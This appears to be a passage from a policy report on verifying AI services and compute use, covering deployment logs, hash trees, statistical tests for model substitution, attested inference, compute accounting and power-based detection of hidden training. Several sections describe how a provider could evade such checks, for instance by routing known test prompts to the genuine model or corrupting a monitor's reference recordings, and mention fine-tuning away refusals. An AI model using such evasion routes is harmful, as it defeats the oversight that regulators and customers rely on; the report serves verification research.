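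Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system will need a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change after launch that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning in use, changes the provider set out in advance in the technical documentation don't count. A customer who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties.

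Suppose the letter-summarising tool built on Model M counted as high-risk. Using it to decide which patients a doctor sees first would clearly need a new assessment, because that is a new purpose. A rewritten system prompt is harder to classify. It would need a new assessment only if it affected compliance, and the provider usually runs the tests that would show whether it did.

For general-purpose models, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines use training compute instead. A company that modifies another company's model generally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Model M, that would be 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing harmful requests can take a tiny fraction of that. Abraham and Bucknall also object that the threshold mainly covers fine-tuning and misses many changes to the rest of the service.

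The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers agree future changes with it in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes each intended change, the method for developing and testing it, and its likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. Other significant changes still require a new application.

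For example, a company that sells software for finding fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require the retrained version to find at least 95 per cent of the fractures in a fixed set of images. If it found only 94 per cent, the company could not release it under the plan. So the regulator sets the pass mark before the company has a finished update to sell.

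Body B could do the same for Model M by allowing Company D to update the safety filter if the new version still refused at least 980 of 1,000 harmful requests. This would work less well for a new version of the model itself, because retraining a general-purpose model can change behaviour that nobody thought to put in the plan.

Abraham and Bucknall propose that a company's duties depend on how its system changes. A large shift in capabilities or refusals would require a full re-evaluation, while a measurable drift in answers would require new documentation. The company would have to log and disclose any change to a component, such as the system prompt, a filter or the reasoning limit, within a fixed period. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations, and they warn that a company could keep the system's answers to the reference questions stable while its answers to other questions drifted.

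Customers can also set their own rules. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti and Oyinloye, 2026) proposes that an organisation using a hosted model write down how the model may behave, test each new version against the organisation's own main risks, and block any version that fails. In the paper's exploratory tests, this approach revealed faults that overall scores had missed. A clinic can block an update only if Company D announces it and keeps the old version available.

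### What a useful deployment log contains

An investigator applying any of these rules has to know what was running on a particular day. The table shows what Company D could record each time a clinic asks for a summary.

| Field | Example | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Time and request number | 3 December 2026, 09:14:07.212; no. 48,210,553 | The order of requests, and whether any numbers are missing |
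| Customer | Clinic 118 | Who received answers from a faulty version |
| Weights and precision | 7c1e90ab, 16-bit | Whether this was the certified file |
| Adapter, system prompt, tools | None; prompt hash 52d0e7f3; none | Whether the rest of the service had changed |
| Safety filter | Version 2.3, switched on, request passed | Whether Company D met the conditions of use |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, random seed 90417 | How to rerun the request |
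| Tokens | 1,904 in; 2,310 for reasoning; 288 out | How much reasoning the model did, and whether the bill matches |
| Machine | Server 0412 | Which other requests a faulty machine handled |
| Request and answer | Two salted hashes | Whether a text the clinic kept is the one the service handled |

A salt is a random number that the software adds to a text before hashing it. Without one, someone who suspected that a short message said "patient is HIV positive" could hash that sentence and check whether the result matched the message's hash.

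Company D also needs a record of who approved each change to the service, when it took effect and which tests the new version passed. Without this record, an investigator could see from the request log that the system prompt changed on 14 November, but not why.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon, and found that all four already report the tokens used for each request. Customers get much weaker evidence of which model produced the response, because the model name included with it is, as Abraham and Bucknall point out, only the provider's own statement.

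### What was configured and what ran

A hash in a deployment log, such as "7c1e90ab", is evidence of what ran only if a program computed it from the weights as the server loaded them. The value could instead come from a settings file that an engineer wrote months earlier.

NVIDIA's *Validating GPU Platforms with Runtime AI Inventory* (2026) separates these two kinds of record for a whole cluster of machines. NVIDIA's AI Cluster Runtime produces a "recipe" that specifies the intended versions of the drivers, operating system and other platform software. k8s-aibom, an open-source program created by Google, then monitors what is running through Kubernetes, the software that starts and stops programs across the cluster, and writes an AI bill of materials for each AI workload it recognises.

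The recipe can't replace the inventory, because other teams update their own programs without changing the recipe. Version labels are unreliable too. Engineers often ask for the version labelled "latest", and two machines that fetched it in different weeks can run different code.

The inventory covers only supported types of workload that show a recognised sign of AI use, and administrators choose which parts of the cluster to include. Because it relies on information from Kubernetes, it probably wouldn't detect a program loading different weights after starting. It also doesn't link any workload to a particular answer. If Company D used the inventory, Body B would learn more about the cluster than it could from the settings files, but would still be relying on software that Company D controls.

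### How a hash tree protects a log

Company D could edit its log after an accident. Linking each entry to the next with a hash would expose this, but to check one entry, an auditor might have to work through millions of others. A hash tree, the Merkle tree that *SciCheck* uses for checkpoints, makes the check much shorter. With eight entries, it works like this:

1. The software hashes each entry, which gives eight hashes.
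2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four.
3. It repeats this to get two hashes and then one, called the root.
4. Company D publishes the root somewhere it can't later change, for example by sending a signed copy to Body B.

Each hash above the bottom row comes from the two below it:

parent = H(left hash, right hash)

If Company D later changes a single character in entry 3, that entry's hash changes, and so does every hash above it, including the root. The new root no longer matches the one Body B holds.

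To prove that entry 3 is in the log, Company D gives Body B the entry and three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. Body B hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the published root. Body B doesn't need to see the other entries, which matters when they are about other clinics' patients.

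The proof needs one more hash each time the log doubles. Since 2^30 is about 1.07 billion, Company D can use 30 hashes to prove that a log of a billion entries contains a particular entry. At 32 bytes each, the hashes take up less than a kilobyte.

A hash tree reveals changes made after Company D published the root. Like a digital signature, it can't expose a false entry, such as "filter on" when the filter was off, or a request that the server never logged. If Company D publishes a root once a day, it has up to a day to rewrite an entry without the hash tree revealing the change.

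Customers can help find omissions. Company D could send each clinic a signed receipt containing the hash of its log entry, and the clinic could later ask for proof that the entry is in the tree. If Company D couldn't provide this proof, the clinic would have signed evidence of an omission. This method works only for requests whose senders keep and check their receipts. Everyone also needs to see the same root, or Company D could keep one log for clinics and another for Body B.

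### Testing the service from outside

A customer who can't see the logs can still compare the service's answers with those of the genuine model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collected answers from both to the same 25 prompts, about ten answers per prompt. They measured the similarity of two answers by counting the positions where both had the same token, then calculated a distance between the two sets:

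distance = similarity within the genuine answers + similarity within the service's answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

Each similarity is an average over many pairs. If the service runs the genuine model, its answers should resemble the genuine answers as much as the genuine answers resemble each other, so the distance should be close to zero.

In simulations, the test's median power, or chance of flagging a model that has changed, was 77.4 per cent against compressed and watermarked models. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 each. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. The test can't show whether a company compressed the model, changed it in some other way or made a mistake in its software.

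*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) showed how a dishonest provider could avoid detection. When only 20 per cent of the answers came from a compressed model, a detection test flagged the service no more often than it would flag an honest one. Programs trained to recognise a model by its writing style did no better than chance at telling compressed models from the originals. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

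*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test designed for partial substitution. The tester runs the genuine model on each answer from the service and calculates how surprising the answer is. For token t, the surprisal sₜ is −ln of the probability that the genuine model gave to that token. Hₜ is the surprisal the model would expect on average at that point, and σₜ² is its variance. The score for the whole answer is:

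z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

Honest providers run the same model with different settings, such as a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random. This shifts all the scores together. The test therefore finds the temperature at which the scores centre on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It flags the service if the count is higher than the genuine model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

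With 200 requests, costing less than $0.16, the test falsely flagged each of 26 honest services at most 6.9 per cent of the time. When a substitute wrote 10 per cent of the answers, the test detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting, where an older Qwen model stood in for a newer one, the test never detected substitution at 10 per cent, even with 400 requests. When the older model wrote a quarter of the answers, the test detected it only 7 per cent of the time.

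The company also ran adapted versions of two older tests under its stricter conditions, and neither detected 10 per cent substitution. One was Gao and colleagues' test. The other, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), checks where an answer from the service ranks among many produced by the genuine model. The company had an interest in its own new test comparing well, but Cai and colleagues had already found the same weakness in Gao's test.

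Rerunning a request with the same random seed gives much stronger evidence. Many services choose each token by adding random noise to the model's scores and taking the highest result. A verifier who knows the seed can reproduce the noise and check which token the genuine model would have chosen. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98 per cent of tokens matched when the provider was honest. Within 300 tokens, they could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly. The strength of this test is a good reason to record the seed in the deployment log.

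All these methods are harder to use when the developer keeps the weights secret, as Company D does. Body B could save the answers it received during certification and use Gao's test to compare them with new ones. This might show that the service had changed since then, but not whether it ever ran the certified file. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* reports a method, tried on 131 services, that detects changes at a thirtieth of the cost of alternatives. Body B would also need permission to run these tests, because six of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied have terms that prohibit benchmarking or could be read that way.

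Buying from an unofficial reseller adds another company that the customer has to trust. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models sold by three resellers, using questions designed to draw a recognisable pattern of answers, or "fingerprint", from each model. Eleven failed the fingerprint test. Gemini-2.5-flash answered about 84 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37 per cent through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint is evidence of which model is running but doesn't prove it.

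### Attested inference and receipts

Hardware attestation can also tie a single answer to a file. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes how the verifier first sends the machine a random number, which the processor includes in its signed report on the software it started. This stops the operator from reusing an old report.

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) extends the check to a language model's answers:

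1. When the machine starts, the protected software hashes the model's weights and signs the result.
2. For each answer, it signs a hash that combines the system prompt, the input, the signed record of the weights and the output.
3. The verifier checks the signatures and recomputes the hashes of the texts it holds.

A clinic could then compare the hash of the weights with the one on Model M's certificate. Large models run mostly on graphics chips, so the protection has to cover those as well as the main processor. *KNOX* (2026) therefore includes the graphics chip's attestation in the signed record of each answer.

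The performance loss from secure mode seems manageable. Cai and colleagues ran a model with 8 billion parameters on one chip and found that secure mode reduced its output by less than 3 per cent when it handled 64 requests at once, but by about 15 per cent when it handled only one. Yet Ansari found that none of the four large providers offered attested inference through its model service in May 2026. Google sells secure machines and NVIDIA's chips support the method, so Ansari attributes the gap to the providers' product decisions rather than missing technology.

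As with training, customers still have to trust the chip maker. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, adds that this kind of attestation doesn't cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. Song also dismisses receipts that the provider signs, because the provider is the one who might be cheating.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that hardware, rather than the provider, sign claims about a chip's work. Each AI chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof case with a small "guarantee processor" that monitors all data going in and out. This processor could sign the claims, which would serve as receipts. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its signing key. Its design would be open source so that rival states could inspect it.

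The guarantee processor could also enforce rules. It could keep a model's weights encrypted except on approved devices, and let the model run only with particular safeguards in place. Company D could not then switch off filter 2.3 without stopping the service. No such device was available when Petrie and colleagues wrote, and they expected early versions to be less secure and to support only simpler rules.

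Song's alternative is a zero-knowledge proof for each answer, which requires no trust in the hardware. The provider first commits to the weights, the hidden prompts and the sampling rule. After each answer, software proves that randomly chosen parts of the computation followed them. As with spot-checks of training, the software has to check more parts to catch smaller deviations. The default settings are designed to catch a provider only if at least half of the computation is wrong. Catching a provider when only a tenth is wrong would take about 6.6 times as much work. Song chose the default because running a cheaper model usually affects nearly all of the computation, but a provider that substituted slightly less than half could pass every time. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took about seven and a half minutes on a graphics chip, so the method is not yet practical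 for a service like Model M.

### Open weights, internal models and deleted data

If Company D published Model M's weights, anyone could check a copy against the hash on the certificate. But people who download the weights can leave out the safety filter, which is a separate program, and can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. A certificate for an open model should therefore rest on tests without the filter, and each hospital that runs its own copy would need approval for its own service. Companies that host open models could make this easier. Abraham and Bucknall found that Replicate identifies each version by a hash of its contents, so a tester can return to the exact version it tested. Of the seven hosts they studied, only Together AI disclosed how much it had compressed its models.

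A model that only the developer's staff use has no outside customers to test it or keep receipts. Researchers may replace it with a newer checkpoint every few days, so there is no launch date on which to compare hashes. Ansari notes that the EU AI Act covers internal use with only narrow exceptions, but that nobody has worked out in detail how its duties apply to inference. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these summaries need not show which checkpoint was running on a given day. An auditor would need the developer's own log, with a hash of every checkpoint that staff could use. A developer that sent the root of that log to an outside body every day could not quietly rewrite the log after an accident.

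Some customers don't want the provider to keep their data. OpenAI normally keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, according to Ansari, but also offers a "Zero Data Retention" option. A clinic sending patients' letters would probably want something similar. Company D could still keep the version numbers, filter results, token counts and salted hashes, while the clinic kept the letter, the summary and the salts. If a doctor later complained about a summary, the clinic could prove which text the service produced and which version wrote it.

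But Company D could not search those hashes for signs of misuse, because the text of a request cannot be read from its hash. Secure hardware could attest that filter 2.3 had checked each request before the service deleted the text. If the filter wrongly passed a harmful request and the customer also deleted its copy, though, no one could discover the mistake from the log.

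## How can an outsider know that no computing went unrecorded?

Body B can check the record of Model M's training against the model, the chips or a rerun of the work. It can't do this for a training run that Company D never recorded. To find such a run, an outsider has to work out how much computing Company D's chips could have done and ask what all of it was for.

An outsider needs to rule out unrecorded computing only for some claims. Good records of a single training run are enough to check the claim "Company D trained Model M with 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP." But "Company D trained no other model above 10^25 FLOP this year" is a claim about everything else the company's chips did, so even a perfect record of Model M's training is no evidence for it. A promise to pause training is a negative claim of this kind, and so is a company's statement that it has reported every model above a legal threshold.

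### Declared and undeclared work

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides the problem into four checks. Two are about declared work, the computing that an operator has reported. The verifier has to confirm that the operator did the work it described, for example by rerunning part of it, and that the work obeyed the rules. The other two are about undeclared work, and require the verifier to confirm that the known data centres did nothing else on a large scale and that the operator has no hidden ones.

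A dishonest operator needs to get past only one of these checks, so a scheme is roughly as strong as its weakest check. If inspectors would catch a false training record 99 per cent of the time but a hidden data centre only 20 per cent of the time, a cheating company would hide the data centre. Small violations can also add up across the checks, so the paper suggests giving each check a stricter limit, such as half the overall limit.

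The paper covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end AI chips running for several months. Smaller jobs could fall within the measurement error, and searching for them would mean monitoring a much larger amount of ordinary equipment. These methods might therefore show that nobody secretly trained a frontier model, but they probably couldn't rule out secret fine-tuning.

### Compute accounting

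Compute accounting means adding up all declared work and comparing the total with what the known chips could have done. Chips are easier to account for than the other things AI development needs. Electricity has too many other uses, while data and algorithms take up so little space that they are easy to hide.

Suppose Company D has a site with 100,000 chips, and its declared work accounts for 95 per cent of their time over 60 days. The missing 5 per cent is equivalent to 5,000 chips running throughout. At the speed and utilisation in the earlier examples, they could do:

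5,000 × 10^15 × 5.18 × 10^6 × 0.40 ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The unexplained operations are enough to train a model at the EU's threshold. There may be an innocent explanation, since chips break down and sit idle. But with an error of 5 per cent, Company D can't show that it trained no undeclared model of that size. At a site with 10,000 chips, the same percentage would leave only about 10^24 operations unexplained.

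The accounts are difficult to draw up because the operator declares operations, while the verifier can most easily count the hours for which chips were active. One way to convert between them is:

chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. The verifier can't rely on the operator's figure, because an operator that understated its utilisation would appear to need more chip time than it did. The verifier therefore assumes that the operator used its chips efficiently, but this can make an honest company look suspicious. Training Model M 2.0 took 20,000 chips 60 days, or 28.8 million chip-hours, at 40 per cent utilisation. If the verifier assumes 50 per cent, the declared training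 accounts for only 23.0 million chip-hours, leaving a fifth of the total unexplained. The paper suggests basing the assumption on what similar projects have achieved, and offering technical help to companies that fall short.

Another approach is to measure electricity, since every operation uses some energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a verifier could fail to exclude even with a perfectly accurate meter. The meter shows only the total energy, and the same declared work can honestly use more or less of it. This gives a limit on hidden work:

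hidden operations ≤ (E_max − E_min) ÷ e

E_max is the most energy that the declared work and overheads such as cooling could have used, E_min is the least they could have used, and e is the least energy that a hidden operation could use. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

Measurements on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, gave a worst-case limit of 1.16 times the chips' peak capacity for the declared type of arithmetic, so the meter alone ruled out almost no unrecorded computing. The limit can exceed 1 because chips do some other types of arithmetic faster. Kimpson and colleagues reduced it to 0.059 times peak capacity by adding the strictest conditions they considered, including that the verifier could rerun the declared work under observed conditions.

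The error is 5.9 per cent of peak capacity, so it is a larger share of the computing the chips normally achieve. If the same figure applied to the site with 100,000 chips, the verifier could not rule out about 3.1 × 10^25 hidden operations in 60 days, roughly the number used to train the first Model M.

Someone therefore has to decide how large a gap is acceptable. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, compares this decision to the nuclear test-ban talks of the early 1960s. Seismologists couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, and inspections to check could also be used for spying. The numbers of inspections that the two sides proposed were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, not technical findings. The two sides failed to agree on a complete ban, and the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests.

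### How many records to check

The accounts are only as good as the declarations in them. A verifier can't investigate every job at a large site, but it can investigate a random sample. The chance of finding at least one false record follows the same formula as for spot-checks of a training run, with f as the share of records that are false and n as the number of checks:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1 per cent of the records are false, a verifier that checks 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.99^300). This holds whether Company D has 100,000 records or 100 million. If only one record in 10,000 is false, the verifier needs about 30,000 checks for the same confidence. The formula also assumes that the verifier recognises every false record it checks. If it recognises only half of them, it needs about 600 checks instead of 300.

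A sample of records can give too much weight to small jobs, because one record might describe 5,000 chips working for 60 days and another a single chip working for a minute. Drawing chip-hours at random would be better, because larger jobs would be more likely to come up.

Sampling chip-hours instead of entries from Company D's own list can also help a verifier find missing records. For example, the verifier could ask what chip 41,207 was doing between 14:00 and 15:00 on 9 October. If Company D had no record for that hour, it would have to explain why. But the verifier needs a list of the chips from a source other than Company D, such as the manufacturer or a physical inspection.

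### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes six largely independent sources of evidence, which it calls layers. In a full version, each layer could cover both declared and undeclared work.

| Layer | How it could reveal undeclared work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features on AI chips | Chips sign a record of each job | Limited versions exist, but are probably not secure enough against a hostile state |
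| Network taps | Separate devices record data passing between machines, for comparison with the declared work | Engineers would have to redesign hardware around the chips for the strongest versions |
| Analogue sensors | Meters measure power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals | Could fit existing data centres, but the analysis is unsolved and imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Could start with little preparation |
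| Interviews | Verifiers question employees | Could start with little preparation, but accomplices may lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies gather evidence without the operator's help | Already exists, but other countries may be unable to check the findings |

On-chip features would give the most detailed view of the computing, but they are the hardest to repair. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's such features. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors are separate devices, so a verifier could get them from suppliers it trusts and replace faulty devices more cheaply.

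The three layers that rely on people are less precise but more practical for now. Whistleblower protections, for example, are easy to implement and require no technical research, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, in its *Summary* (2026) of research on verifying limits to AI development.

A large AI project gives many people a chance to notice something wrong. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 to Gemini. Those counts leave out many of the people who build and maintain data centres, who might also know about attempts to tamper with chips or meters. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that companies regularly send relevant employees to an office that the verifier controls. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so that the employer couldn't tell who had reported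 something. Employees could also check the parts of the company's declarations that they know about, and receive a reward if investigators confirm their report.

The main weakness is that a company could limit the secret to a small, loyal group. This will become easier as AI does more of the engineering, although people may still have to run the organisation and maintain the buildings.

Using several layers reduces the chance of missing a violation. If two layers each missed a hidden training run 30 per cent of the time, and their failures were unrelated, both would miss it only 9 per cent of the time. But their failures may be related. For example, taps and power meters would both miss a run in a data centre the verifier didn't know about.

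### A design for states that don't trust each other's chips

Network taps raise a problem of trust on both sides. If the verifier supplies the tap, the operator may suspect that it steals data. If the operator supplies it, the verifier may suspect that it leaves things out. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper, proposes a system that doesn't need any chip that both sides trust:

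1. Optical splitters copy the data entering and leaving a group of AI servers. Network taps hash the copies.
2. Only the hashes go to the verifier. The operator calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the data, to confirm that the taps sent nothing else.
3. The operator keeps the data and writes a manifest stating what each part of it was, such as the answer to a particular request.
4. Later, the verifier chooses some hashes at random. The operator must put the matching data into an isolated room at its own site.
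5. Each side has its own computers in the room. They check the data against the hashes and the manifest, rerun the declared work and test whether it followed the rules.
6. If both sides' computers reach the same verdict, it leaves the room. The data stays inside.

Both sides would still have to inspect the splitters, the one-way links and the enclosures, but these contain no computer logic. The simplest splitter is two fused glass fibres, which an inspector can examine under a microscope. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The design also needs physical security, such as cameras, random inspections and possibly guards.

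*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes taps on every information-carrying wire between a cluster and the outside world, so that nobody could secretly send out the results of undisclosed work through those wires. The taps don't directly measure how much computing takes place, but they help against undeclared work because an operator usually has to get the results out. They record traffic at the boundary because traffic between the chips is much heavier and more expensive to tap. A verifier would need other evidence to find work whose results stayed inside, and Cankaya's design includes optional memory checks and resource accounting for this.

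Cankaya argues that a verifier needs evidence about each piece of AI work, because totals such as training FLOP are not enough to detect secret development or deployment. This is convincing for rules on how people may use a model, because a total can't show what the model was used for. For a rule that limits training compute, a reliable total would be more useful than Cankaya suggests.

The proposal is a working draft, published to invite corrections, and several difficulties remain. An operator who can't produce data that matches the hash fails the challenge. But if a rerun gives a different answer, the cause could be a false declaration or a technical fault, and two rival governments would need an agreed way to find out which. It is also unclear how much of a server's outgoing traffic can be explained by its inputs, since much of that traffic has nothing to do with AI. Cankaya wants equipment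 that is available within months and costs less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 per cent.

### Finding hidden training from electric current

Total energy use is a poor measure of how much computing a chip did, but the pattern of its current over time can show what kind of work it was doing. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used measurements from the chips themselves to identify training with 98.2 per cent accuracy overall, but only 43 to 87 per cent on the hardest disguised cases. The operator controls the chips, though, and could falsify these measurements. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that problem by using a current probe that belongs to the verifier.

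Both methods learn from labelled examples of training, so they may miss a disguise that nobody anticipated. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead tested software that learned only what declared work looks like and flagged anything else.

Kimpson clamped a sensor around a power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and took about 200,000 measurements a second, for a total of 23.4 hours. The chip ran a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle. At other times the chip trained the model, either openly or disguised in one of five ways.

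The software divided the recordings into five-second windows and calculated 25 features of the current in each. It then used an isolation forest, a method that repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a high score to any window that separates from the others after only a few splits. An alarm started when three of five consecutive windows scored above a threshold.

The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of windows containing prohibited training, including windows with any of the five kinds of disguise. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

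One false alarm in 8.8 hours seems excellent for a single chip. If the same rate held across 100,000 chips, however, it would mean:

100,000 ÷ 8.8 ≈ 11,000 false alarms an hour

No inspectorate could investigate all these false alarms. Their rate is also very uncertain. The alarm in the test occurred during the 8.35 hours when the chip was idle. The chip raised no false alarms while generating answers, but it did so for less than half an hour, which is too short to rule out a rate of up to about six an hour. Since a large training run would involve many chips, a verifier might respond only when thousands raised alarms together. But Kimpson tested only one chip, so nobody knows how often false alarms would coincide.

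An alarm shows only that the current looked unlike the declared work, not that the operator trained a model. The alarm was on 99.8 per cent of the time when the chip ran undeclared programs that had nothing to do with AI. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to ask questions but doesn't establish a violation.

The most serious weakness is in the reference, the recordings that define what the software accepts. The verifier has to make these recordings on the operator's chips. If the recordings leave out one kind of declared work, the mistake may be obvious. When Kimpson left out all idle time, for example, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle.

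If the operator secretly trains a model during the reference recordings, the software may then miss hidden training and raise no alarms on declared work, just as it would raise none if the operator were honest. The absence of alarms is therefore evidence that the operator has followed the rules only if the verifier also knows that the recordings were sound.

An honest mistake can have the same effect. The software uses one set of recordings to learn what declared work looks like and another to set the alarm threshold. When Kimpson included idle time in the second set but not the first, the threshold rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 hidden episodes, and it again raised no false alarms.

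Kimpson recommends that the verifier supervise the recordings closely enough to prevent any training. The recordings should also cover several days, because a monitor using a short reference from one session flagged 29 per cent of ordinary answer generation on other days. The verifier should then test the monitor by running training on purpose. One such test would have exposed the monitor with the wrong threshold, which flagged only 0.17 per cent of undisguised training. Tests with undisguised training are not enough, however, because a corrupted monitor can pass them and still miss a disguised run.

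A single power meter for a whole data centre would avoid the need for 100,000 sensors. During large training runs, chips calculate together and then exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) describe software that tracks this rhythm. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs in five-minute observations, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, which would mean about three false alarms a day for the whole site.

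The most effective disguise tested hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute observations, but the software still detected at least 87 per cent of these runs over a full day. In small-scale experiments, the disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to train a model equally well. The results are encouraging, but the power data came from a simulation. Other equipment whose power use has a similar rhythm can also cause false alarms.

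### Hidden data centres and the location of chips

Meters and taps are useless at a site the verifier doesn't know about. Satellite images, building inspections and suppliers' records can help find such a site, but an operator could build underground or spread the work over many smaller sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore also proposes tracking a random sample of AI chips from factory to destruction, to check that nobody is secretly collecting large numbers of them. Chips already in use are a problem for this method, because their owners and locations may be unknown.

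A chip could also help show where it is. In one common proposal, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply shows little about the chip's distance, since the delay may come from the network.

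Much of the interest in location checks comes from US export controls. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes location checks as a key proposal for enforcing the controls against large-scale smuggling. The proposed Chip Security Act would require location checks on advanced AI chips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Chip Tracking* (2026), it was one of three chip-security bills the Senate was considering for its annual defence bill in November.

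The industry's position has been inconsistent. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a member of Congress who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment.

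Less than three weeks after that interview appeared, Nvidia announced location checks of its own. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers* reports that cloud companies outside the US that rent out Nvidia's data-centre chips will now have to prove where the chips are. *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that these companies must run Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software and that Nvidia will also send inspectors to their sites.

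This is strong evidence that location checks are feasible, at least for companies that depend on Nvidia for chips. The inspections are important because a visit provides stronger evidence than software on an operator's own machines. But the requirement doesn't cover cloud companies in the US or chips from other manufacturers, and a chip in the right building can still run undeclared work.

For compute accounting, the main benefit would be a more reliable list of chips. If Company D declared 100,000 chips and kept another 5,000 at a secret site, the hidden chips could also do about 10^25 operations in 60 days. The declared site's accounts could still balance, so the verifier would see no gap to investigate.

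## Can a company prove how it divides its computing between research and other work?

Suppose a verifier has accounted for every chip that Company D owns, and Company D then announces that it is slowing its capabilities research, the work that makes its models more capable. The verifier can't tell from the total amount of computing whether this is true. Checking the claim requires a record of what the chips were doing and for what purpose, and Company D keeps that record.

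Claims about how a company divides its computing became important in 2026, after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July to support tools for "pacing" AI development and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown in September. In November, AP (2026) reported that an independent group had found Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

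In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project use "pacing" to mean controlling when developers reach a given level of capability. In November the research group, known for its forecasts of AI progress, proposed verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD). These are regular reports of how a company divides its computing between purposes, and an outside auditor checks them. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan for slowing AI needs these reports, because a company could otherwise use unmonitored computing to break the rules. Even a plan that required only safeguards would need evidence that the company hadn't switched them off on some of its chips.

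### From a job log to a published share

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out the procedure. The company first logs every job, with the type of chip, the time and the number of chip-hours. The other details depend on the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Who ran it | What it used | Links to other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner of the job | Code and datasets | Jobs and AI agents it started, and any agent that started it |
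| Customers' requests | Customer's key or login | Model, tokens, and the text unless the customer has opted out of data retention | Whether the exchange feeds into training |
| The company's own use of its models | Internal key | The same | Whether it feeds into training, and any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Owner of the job | The same | The work it monitors |

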